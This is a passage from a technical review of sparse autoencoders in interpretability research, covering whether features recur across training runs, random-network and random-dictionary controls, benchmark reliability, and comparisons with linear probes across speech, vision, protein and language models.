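Features come in no fixed order, so a researcher has to find each feature's counterpart in the other dictionary. One way is to compare directions, either by matching each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity or by pairing all the features one-to-one to maximize the total similarity. This works for SAEs trained on the same layer, and researchers also use it to follow features from one layer of a model to the next. It doesn't work directly between two separately trained models, because their coordinates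 are unrelated.

The other way is to run both SAEs on the same inputs and divide the number of positions where both features are active by the number where at least one is. Aparin and colleagues count a match if this overlap exceeds 0.5. Suppose one feature is active on 100 frames of sound and another on 80, with 60 frames in common. At least one is active on 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 frames, so the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5 and the pair narrowly fails to match. If the second run splits a vowel feature into two equal halves, neither half matches the original, because each has an overlap of 0.5 with it.

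Cosine similarity and activation overlap can give opposite answers. Suppose two runs each cover a circle with sixteen features, one active at a time, and the second set is rotated by half a step. Neighbouring features from the two runs are 11.25° apart, so their cosine is 0.98, a close match. But each feature is active over a 22.5° arc, and the two arcs share only half their length. The shared part is 1/3 of the total arc they cover, too little to count as a match.

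### HuBERT's features on a second run

Aparin and colleagues report that over 50% of their features remain consistent across random seeds. In their detailed results for HuBERT, this share varies with the layer and the test recordings. Each dictionary has 6,144 features. The last column compares the fully trained SAE with the same SAE halfway through training.

| Layer | Second run, speech | Second run, sound effects | Second run, music | Same SAE at halfway, speech |
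|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 447 (7%) | 363 (6%) | 1,532 (25%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 1,395 (23%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,495 (41%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,637 (59%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 2,725 (44%) | 3,390 (55%) | 5,049 (82%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 1,826 (30%) | 2,267 (37%) | 4,340 (71%) |

Of these layers, the claim holds for only layers 10 and 12 on speech, only layer 10 on music, and none on sound effects.

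These percentages probably understate the agreement, though, because the 6,144 features include some that are never active and can't match anything. The last column, which compares the SAE with itself halfway through training, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. At layer 1 the SAE matches only a quarter of its own halfway features, so many of them must be inactive or still changing. From layer 4 onward, a second run finds 71% to 85% as many matches as the halfway SAE does. At layer 1 it finds only 27% as many, so the disagreement there seems real.

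HuBERT and Whisper share far fewer features. They have the most matches at layer 12 on speech, with 180, or 3% of the dictionary. On music, the same layer has six. Unstable SAEs can't explain this, since a second run on HuBERT finds 3,164 matches at that layer. Aparin and colleagues point to differences in the two models' training data and objectives.

Differences in timing could also explain part of the gap. If a HuBERT feature and its Whisper counterpart are each active for five frames, but the Whisper feature starts two frames later, they share three of seven frames, an overlap of 0.43. Both models have features for individual phonemes, so they can share concepts even where their features don't match.

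### Tying features to real activations

The DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 features, whose geometry fits the linear representation hypothesis so poorly, comes from a method designed to make SAEs repeatable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, limit where the directions can go:

1. A clustering algorithm reduces the model's activations to 32,000 typical points, which then stay fixed.
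2. Each direction has to be a weighted average of these points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.
3. A relaxed version adds a small learned correction to each direction, up to a set length.

They measure agreement as the average cosine after the best one-to-one matching, over four runs with different seeds. These are the results for DINOv2:

| | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
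| Agreement between runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Coherence (similarity of the closest directions) | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Stable rank of the dictionary | 141.6 | 5.9 |

Fel and colleagues take an agreement of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a second run. The average isn't enough to establish this, because it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

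The archetypal SAE loses almost no accuracy, but its feature directions are much more similar to one another than the TopK SAE's. Its stable rank of 5.9 means that about 17% of the dictionary's squared length lies along one direction, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. Even unrelated features can therefore have an average cosine of up to 0.17, which could account for some of the agreement between training runs but is well below the observed 0.93.

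The fixed points are a bigger concern. In Fel and colleagues' sample code, every direction starts at one of these points, in a set order, so runs that share the points would start from the same dictionary. Ordinary SAEs usually start from random directions. A fairer test would repeat the clustering for each run, or give the ordinary SAEs a common starting dictionary too.

Features that recur across training runs could still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues tested the method on collages with known contents. Each collage showed four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the SAE had one feature per object in the set. They measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. For DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with a TopK SAE to 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set. Clustering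 alone scored 77%, so the improvement doesn't come just from having good fixed points. This is better evidence for the method than the agreement score, although a researcher studying real photographs doesn't know how many objects to allow for.

### Common features recur and rare ones change

Average agreement over the whole dictionary can be low even when the strongest features are stable across runs. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on CLIP and three similar models, which place pictures and captions in a shared space. Over five runs with 4,096 features each, agreement was 0.16 by the same measure. For the 512 features with the highest average strength in each run, which account for 99% of the total strength, it was 0.92.

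Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that SAEs look unstable because of rare concepts, which change from run to run. Their figures suggest another cause as well. If the top 512 features have an average agreement of 0.92 and the whole dictionary averages 0.16, the other 3,584 must average about 0.05. Random directions would do at least as well, since the best match among several thousand of them usually has a cosine of about 0.1 in a space of this size. Many of the weak features may therefore have barely trained, in which case they provide little evidence about whether the models' rare concepts are stable.

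### One dictionary for three vision models

Researchers can't compare directions from different models, but they can train one SAE on several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues did this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) for DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three models share one list of 6,144 features. At every training step, one randomly chosen encoder computes the feature strengths from its model's activations, and all three decoders use those strengths to reconstruct their own models' activations.

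More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models, but not always on the same patches. About 27% of a feature's activations in DINOv2 fell on patches where it was active in all three models, compared with 33% to 34% in the other two. For the hundred or so features that contribute most to reconstruction, the share was 50% to 80%. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. But they measure importance partly by a feature's average strength. Both that average and the number of patches where the feature is active in all three models rise with how often it is active, so some correlation between importance and universality would appear in any case.

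They also trained an ordinary SAE on each model separately and looked for features that matched the universal ones with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Only 23% of the universal features had a match for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the third model. They take this to suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But ordinary SAEs agree poorly with each other, so a second ordinary SAE might miss many of the same features. The study would need that comparison to support its conclusion.

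Claims that only one model has a feature are also unreliable. One study found features for depth and perspective only in DINOv2, and SigLIP was among the models that appeared to lack them. But Gemma 3's image encoder, which is a version of SigLIP, seems to have them too.

### Pictures and captions

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that almost all the strong features in their four models are active for only one modality, either pictures or captions, even though CLIP learns to place a picture close to its caption. Their modality score divides a feature's average strength on pictures by the sum of its average strengths on pictures and captions. Most features score close to 0 (captions only) or 1 (pictures only).

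Many of these features nevertheless have directions that hardly distinguish pictures from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the TopK rule. Suppose a feature's score before the rule averages 0.20 for captions and 0.18 for pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both. Even the best cutoff would classify only 69% of inputs correctly as captions or pictures. But if a score has to reach 0.24 to be among the k largest, 2.3% of captions pass and only 0.13% of pictures do. About 94% of the inputs that activate the feature are then captions, so a researcher would call it a text feature.

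To find pairs of features that do the same job in the two modalities, they define a *bridge score*. For feature i on pictures and feature j on captions,

Bᵢⱼ = average of (strength of i on a picture × strength of j on its caption) × (dᵢ·dⱼ),

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two directions. The score is high only if the features are active on matching pairs and also point in similar directions. Suppose a picture feature for red buses has a strength of 2 and a caption feature for red buses has a strength of 3, both on the same 1% of pairs, and their directions have a cosine of 0.4. The score is 0.01 × 6 × 0.4 = 0.024.

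However, the bridge score tends to be higher for features that are active on many inputs. If two unrelated features with the same strengths and a cosine of 0.1 were each independently active on a fifth of inputs, both would be active on 4% of inputs, and the pair would also score 0.024 (0.04 × 6 × 0.1). A high score is therefore a reason to examine a pair of features, but it does not prove that they share a meaning.

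In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) instead train the SAE to use the same features for a picture and its caption. They prove that if a dictionary with separate picture and caption features exists, so does one in which every matching pair shares features. But the proof allows one extra feature for every pair, so it doesn't show that such a dictionary can be a practical size.

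The method adds a penalty during training. The penalty is the sum over all features of √(z² + w²), where z is the feature's strength on a picture and w is its strength on the caption. If the picture and caption each activate a different feature at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If they activate the same feature at strength 1, it is √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty favors shared features. The full method also blocks the same random subset of features for both inputs during training, so both must draw on the same remaining set.

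Kaushik and colleagues tested the result by classifying pictures and music using only the SAE's features. For each picture or piece of music, they chose the class whose written name had the most similar features. An SAE that shared no features between modalities couldn't do this. CLAP is a counterpart of CLIP for sound, and the version used here was tuned on music.

| Test | TopK SAE | Penalty only | Penalty and blocking | Original vectors |
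|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures, 10 classes (CLIP) | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet (CLIP) | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Music genres (CLAP) | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Instruments (CLAP) | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

The classes weren't part of the SAE's training, so the shared features aren't just memorised pairs. The penalty may not account for the whole result, because the new SAEs also learn a separate offset for each modality, while a standard SAE has one for both. In the earlier example, subtracting each modality's own average would give pictures and captions the same average score, and equal shares of both would pass the cutoff. Training a standard SAE with two offsets would show how much of the split comes from this difference in averages.

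### Subspaces that recur

Two runs can have no features in common and still represent the same part of activation space. For example, in a four-dimensional subspace, one run might learn the four axes and another might learn (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), both with the opposite directions included. Either set can reconstruct any point in the subspace, but no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7. Training would favour the first set if the activations were sparse along the axes, but neither set if they were spread evenly in all directions.

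In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2, varying only the random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

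The unstable features were also concentrated in fewer dimensions, and the main dimensions from one run accounted well for the unstable features in another. This is limited evidence, because the unstable features fill about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any set of directions. Stronger evidence comes from a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run. It did almost as well on other runs, with an F1 score of roughly 0.7, compared with about 0.18 for calling every feature unstable.

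The training method also affects how much the runs disagree. An SAE with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but it explained less of the variance than the TopK SAE (83% compared with 89%). Increasing k from 32 to 80 in the TopK SAEs raised the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. Longer training made features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after ten billion word pieces.

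Training on too little data makes the problem much worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations. With 5 million activations, only 2% of features had a close match in the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Both smaller runs had reconstruction close to that of the larger run, so checking reconstruction error alone would have missed the difference. Aparin and colleagues trained on about 500 million frames of sound, but medical datasets are often far smaller. The SAE for detecting Parkinson's disease was trained on recordings of only 260 people.

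### What disagreement between runs refutes

If one SAE trained on CLIP has a feature for lighthouses and a second SAE doesn't, the first feature still responds to lighthouses. This can be checked on new pictures, and an ablation can test whether CLIP uses the feature. The disagreement is evidence only against treating either dictionary as the definitive list of CLIP's concepts. According to Ghosh and colleagues, even with unlimited data and perfect training, two runs are guaranteed to agree only if every best solution contains the same features. A circle doesn't meet this condition because four features can rebuild it exactly from any starting angle, so two runs can find different features without either set being wrong.

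Instability weakens claims that a model lacks a feature more than claims that it has one. If an SAE learns a feature in half of all runs, its absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The feature would be absent from five independent runs only 3% of the time, so retraining the SAE is an easy way to check whether a concept is really missing. Counts of features or matched concepts also apply only to the dictionary they came from. *InterPLM*, for instance, kept the best of 20 SAEs at each layer, and the other 19 would have given different totals.

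A feature that recurs in every run may still be an artifact of the training objective rather than one of the model's own concepts, because all the runs share that objective. If the preference for few active features created DINOv2's "rabbit, but not here" feature, it could do so in every run.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used agreement between runs to build a dictionary. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. However, frequently active features are the most likely to reappear, so this selection may discard some of the rare concepts that researchers train SAEs to find.

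## Random baselines and simpler methods

Many studies of SAEs rely on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The SAE rebuilds the model's activations accurately from a few features at a time.
2. People or language models can describe what many features respond to, and some features can detect a labelled concept or change the output in a chosen way.
3. So the features are concepts that the model learned in training and now computes with.

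The conclusion goes well beyond the two premises. Researchers can test it in a setting where it has to be false, either by training an SAE on a network that has learned nothing or by giving the SAE a dictionary of random directions. If the scores stay high, they are not good evidence that the SAE found something the model learned. A more practical test is whether SAE features outperform a simpler method, such as a linear probe, on any task.

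### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Researchers can test the first premise with artificial activations made from known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

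When all directions were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions (those matched by a dictionary direction with a cosine above 0.8). The ordinary TopK SAE found 99.9% of the true directions. When some directions were far more common than others, which is more realistic, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

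Since TopK could find the directions in the easier case, the other SAEs' failure there came from how they were trained. The DINOv2 and speech dictionaries both come from BatchTopK SAEs. These dictionaries may still be right, because real activations differ from this artificial data in many ways, but their good reconstruction doesn't show whether they are.

The scale of the input also affects which features an SAE finds. If a model magnifies one direction 100 times more than another, errors along that direction count 10,000 times as much in the squared loss. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, undid such a magnification in artificial data without losing any information, and the average match between learned and true directions rose from 0.51 to 0.91. When they generated the data so that the magnified version was the natural one, undoing the magnification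 lowered the match from 0.84 to 0.48. Rescaling activations, as whitening does for protein and vision models, can therefore help or hurt, and researchers usually don't know the true directions.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They made some copies by replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another copy was Pythia before its first training step.

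For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and then used them to judge which highlighted words activated each feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

Random networks can produce features that are easy to describe because text already has structure. A language model turns each word piece into a fixed vector. If an activation is a sparse sum Dz and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has new directions but the same strengths z, so an SAE can find the same features. Real layers aren't linear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of random nonlinear layers were still easy to rebuild from a few features, sometimes easier than the inputs. They did not determine how much of this structure the random layers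 preserve and how much they create.

One feature from an untrained Pythia is active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. The feature is easy to describe correctly, but the network doesn't distinguish between the word's meanings.

As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained Pythia a new random vector each time a token occurred. The description scores fell to about chance even though the weights were unchanged, so consistent inputs evidently matter more for this score than learned weights do.

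The trained and random networks did differ in how widely each feature's activity was spread across word pieces. Heap and colleagues measured this spread as an entropy, which is 0 for a feature active on a single word piece and 3 bits for one equally active on eight. The entropy rose with depth in trained models and stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many word pieces and still fitted their descriptions well. The SAEs had therefore found something that Pythia learned, although the average score did not show it.

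Concepts that depend on several inputs at once should separate trained networks from random ones more clearly. In chess, for example, whether a knight attacks two pieces at once depends on the positions of all three, and a random layer has not been trained to detect this. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

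Images and time series also have their own structure. Olshausen and Field obtained oriented edges from raw pixels without any network, so finding an edge feature in an early layer of a vision model is little evidence of what training added.

For time series, the features of Liu and Xie's TSAE had correlations of 0.54 to 0.57 with properties of the signal such as slope. If half of the variation in a forecaster's input segments came from their slope and half from noise, more than half of all random weighted sums of the input values would also have an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the slope. The TSAE correlations would be easier to interpret alongside those for an untrained forecaster.

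### What survived when InterPLM shuffled ESM-2's weights

*InterPLM* ran this control on a protein model, ESM-2, by shuffling the values within each weight matrix, which keeps their mean and spread, and training new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each closely matched a single type of amino acid.

This fits the explanation for Pythia. Each amino acid enters ESM-2 as a fixed vector, so a random network can pass on information about which amino acid is present, such as glycine. A binding site depends on the surrounding residues, and features for such concepts disappeared in the shuffled model. The researchers tried six training settings per layer for the shuffled model and 20 for the real one, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 0 concepts and as many as 143.

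The choice of score matters a lot here. A language model could easily describe a feature that is active on every glycine, so scores for description quality might have differed much less between the real and shuffled models.

*InterPLM* also steered two kinds of glycine feature in the trained ESM-2. One kind is active on glycines in general, and the other on the glycines at every third position in collagen, a structural protein. The researchers took a short sequence with a glycine and a hidden residue three places later, and raised the features only at the glycine. The general features affected only that position, while the collagen features also made ESM-2 more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position. The researchers tested only a few sequences, but the result suggests that the collagen features capture a pattern ESM-2 learned, whereas a shuffled network could also produce general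 glycine features.

A feature can be useful to a model even if an untrained network has it too. For example, ESM-2 presumably uses information about which residues are glycines. The random-network control tests only whether training produced a feature.

### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues also kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used activations from the middle of Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter version and dictionaries of 73,728 features, and they trained three restricted SAEs alongside an ordinary one:

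- *Frozen decoder*: the directions in the dictionary are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting point has to stay at or above 0.8.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's rows are random and never change, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each feature. The SAE learns thresholds and the decoder.

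They scored the SAEs partly with tests from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard suite for language models. In one test, a classifier has to recognise a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single best feature. In another, researchers edit features to change one fact without disturbing others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still predicts that people there speak French. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, using the better of two ways to draw the random directions.

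| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy from one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

On a fourth test, in which a language model describes features and predicts where they are active, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

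Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true only if we take the best baseline for each test separately. The frozen decoder comes close on classification but not on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Their significance tests, which cover three model layers and two kinds of SAE, favoured the fully trained SAE in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

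The editing score also makes weak SAEs look better than they are. It averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact but always leaves the others unchanged, so it should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is only slightly better than doing nothing. At a later layer of Gemma 2, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, which suggests that none of them could edit facts there.

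The soft-frozen SAE is the most impressive baseline, but it is less random than its name implies. If a concept's direction f is at right angles to a feature's random starting direction r, the feature can still move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these restricted directions have essentially no chance of lining up closely with an arbitrary concept, but a partial match may be enough for the tests. When they raised the required cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which limits the match to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That result better supports their view that the test doesn't need accurate directions.

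Random directions can do fairly well partly because there are so many of them. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given concept. If nearly all the variation lay in 50 dimensions and the random directions did too, the best cosine would be above 0.5. The frozen decoder in the table draws its directions from a distribution that follows the variation in Gemma's activations, so it gets closer matches than evenly spread directions would.

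Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. This is reasonable, because if a random dictionary passes a test, passing it is poor evidence that a trained dictionary found the model's concepts, but doesn't show that it failed to find them.

They also made a small comparison on CLIP, using SAEs trained by Joseph and colleagues. At four layers, they compared pictures that activate rarely active features in these SAEs with pictures for SAEs with random weights. Some trained features showed clearer concepts at two of the layers, but many were ambiguous at the other two. They judged this by eye and give no scores, so it is hard to say how large the difference is.

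### How reliable the tests are

Two SAEs can also get similar scores because the test is too noisy to separate them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the *SAEBench* tests five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart two SAEs must score for a single run of each to establish a difference.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
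|---|---|---|
| Classification from one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Classification from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Classification from five features, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Descriptions by a language model | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing facts | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Selective removal of a concept, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' classification test on the five datasets, the gap between fully trained and frozen-decoder SAEs was 0.029 when the classifier could use one feature, too small for a single run to detect reliably. With five features, the gap grew to 0.052, more than four times the smallest difference that the five-feature test can reliably detect. That threshold doesn't account for the added noise from retraining the SAEs, but the fully trained SAE probably has an advantage that the one-feature test largely misses.

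Chanin also tracked the scores during SAE training. Two tests measure whether removing a small group of features removes one concept and spares others. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends dropping both tests.

This weakens one of the main results in *SAEBench*. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct activations from nested parts of their dictionary, did best on five of eight measures despite slightly worse reconstruction. Chanin rejects two of those five measures, but the other three still favour Matryoshka SAEs.

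Small differences between similar SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

Research on images, sound and time series often uses measures made for a single study, such as the Monosemanticity Score or TSAE's rate of feature switching. Researchers could easily apply Chanin's two checks to these measures. They could score the same SAE several times where the measure involves random sampling, and check that the score improves as the SAE trains. Without repeated scoring, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two SAE designs is hard to interpret.

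### Linear probes against SAE features in text

If an SAE separates a model's concepts, its features should be good inputs for a classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared this with classifiers that used the original activations of the language model Gemma 2, including linear probes, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

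Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test result makes SAEs look too good. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using validation data to choose a method for each task, then measuring that method on the test data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers among the options. With plenty of data, an SAE classifier had the best validation result on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance.

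They then tried harder conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help:

- With as few as 2 and up to 1,024 training examples, adding SAE classifiers brought no average improvement.
- The same was true when one class was much rarer than the other.
- When some training labels were wrong, a plain linear probe did at least as well on average.
- When the test data differed from the training data, SAE classifiers often did worse than a linear probe.

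One feature shows how the last of these can happen. It recognised English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.99. On French translations of the test sentences, this fell to 0.64 because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain why an earlier comparison by other researchers slightly favoured SAEs. That study took the highest value anywhere in the text for each SAE feature and each neuron, which suits SAE features but not neurons. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own comparison, SAE classifiers that could use the whole text beat a probe on the last word piece in 19.6% of tasks. The share fell to 8.7% when they used a probe that learned to combine the original activations across word pieces. The same problem arises in studies of images and sound, because a classifier that uses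 a whole recording has an advantage over a probe on one frame, whether or not it uses an SAE.

SAE features were more useful for inspecting data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabelled. A linear probe also revealed the problem, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Another feature separated human text from AI text mainly by punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A probe could reveal this too, but only after being run on a large amount of other text, whereas the SAE feature came with examples and a description.

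### When a sparse code should help

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. With enough labelled examples, a good classifier trained on the activation should do at least as well as one trained on the features. An SAE may help most when labels are scarce, because it has already learned from many unlabelled activations.

Suppose a researcher has 20 labelled examples, ten from each class, and one of the 16,384 features in a dictionary tracks the concept perfectly. A feature that switches on and off at random has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching all 20 labels. The dictionary would contain at most 0.016 false matches on average, so 20 examples are usually enough to find the right feature. A linear probe on 2,304 numbers, however, can normally fit any labelling of 20 examples perfectly. Its accuracy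 on those examples therefore doesn't show whether it has learned the concept, and it needs a penalty for large weights to arrive at a sensible rule.

This advantage depends on the dictionary having a feature that closely matches the concept. If the concept is spread over 50 features, or its best feature misses a third of the cases, the SAE loses accuracy that more labels can't restore. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain even with very few examples. Close matches may be uncommon for the concepts they tested, or penalised probes may work better with few labels than this simple argument suggests.

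Proteins look like a favourable case, because *InterPLM* used five million unlabelled protein sequences, while laboratory measurements of a protein's function are slow and expensive. The Parkinson's study is a less favourable case, because its SAE and classifier learned from the same small set of recordings. An SAE could help more there if it first trained on a large collection of unlabelled speech, provided it learned features relevant to the disease.

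The results outside text are mixed. A linear probe clearly beat the best TopK SAE on biological labels in the largest ESM-2, and a linear probe also beat the best single SAE feature at predicting whether the Sokoban agent would move left next. SAE features and raw activations from OpenVLA were about equally good at predicting a robot's failures. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* likewise reports that its SAE maintained the model's predictive performance, not that it improved it.

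An interpretability method can still be useful even when it only matches a simpler method. If a monitor built from named features detects failures as well as one built from raw activations, an engineer can also see what triggered an alarm, provided the names are correct.

### Controls in the non-text studies

The controls that researchers have run outside text rule out different explanations.

| Claim | Comparison made | A further test |
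|---|---|---|
| ESM-2's features match biological annotations | SAE on ESM-2 with shuffled weights | Random dictionary on the trained ESM-2 |
| DINOv2's features cover whole categories of object | Random directions in DINOv2 | SAE on an untrained DINOv2 |
| CLIP's features show coherent concepts | SAEs with random weights, judged by eye | The same comparison with scores |
| PatchTST's features follow properties of the signal | Other trained SAEs | SAE on an untrained PatchTST |

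The protein result is the strongest of these because shuffling the network removed every match to a Swiss-Prot concept. It doesn't show that ESM-2 needs a learned dictionary, though, because the study's only other baseline was ESM-2's own neurons. A random dictionary as large as the SAE's would have many more chances to match a concept than the neurons do.

The time-series study compares several trained SAEs. This can show which design works best, but if the properties are easy to detect in the raw signal, every design will detect them, whatever the forecaster has learned. Similarly, a phoneme feature in HuBERT may partly reflect the audio itself, because vowels differ in which frequencies are strongest and an untrained network would preserve some of that difference. An untrained network would be less likely to produce a feature that recognises the same phoneme across many speakers and contexts.

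A study without an untrained-network control can still support the claim that a feature detects a concept in new data, which is enough for monitoring, but it provides weaker evidence that the model learned the concept. Without a random-dictionary control, it also provides weaker evidence that the SAE's particular directions are ones the model itself uses. Even well-controlled steering or ablation experiments can't show that training the SAE was necessary to find a direction.

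These controls take about as much compute to train as the original SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, for a language model with two billion parameters. The small version of ESM-2 has eight million parameters, so compute shouldn't be much of an obstacle for it.
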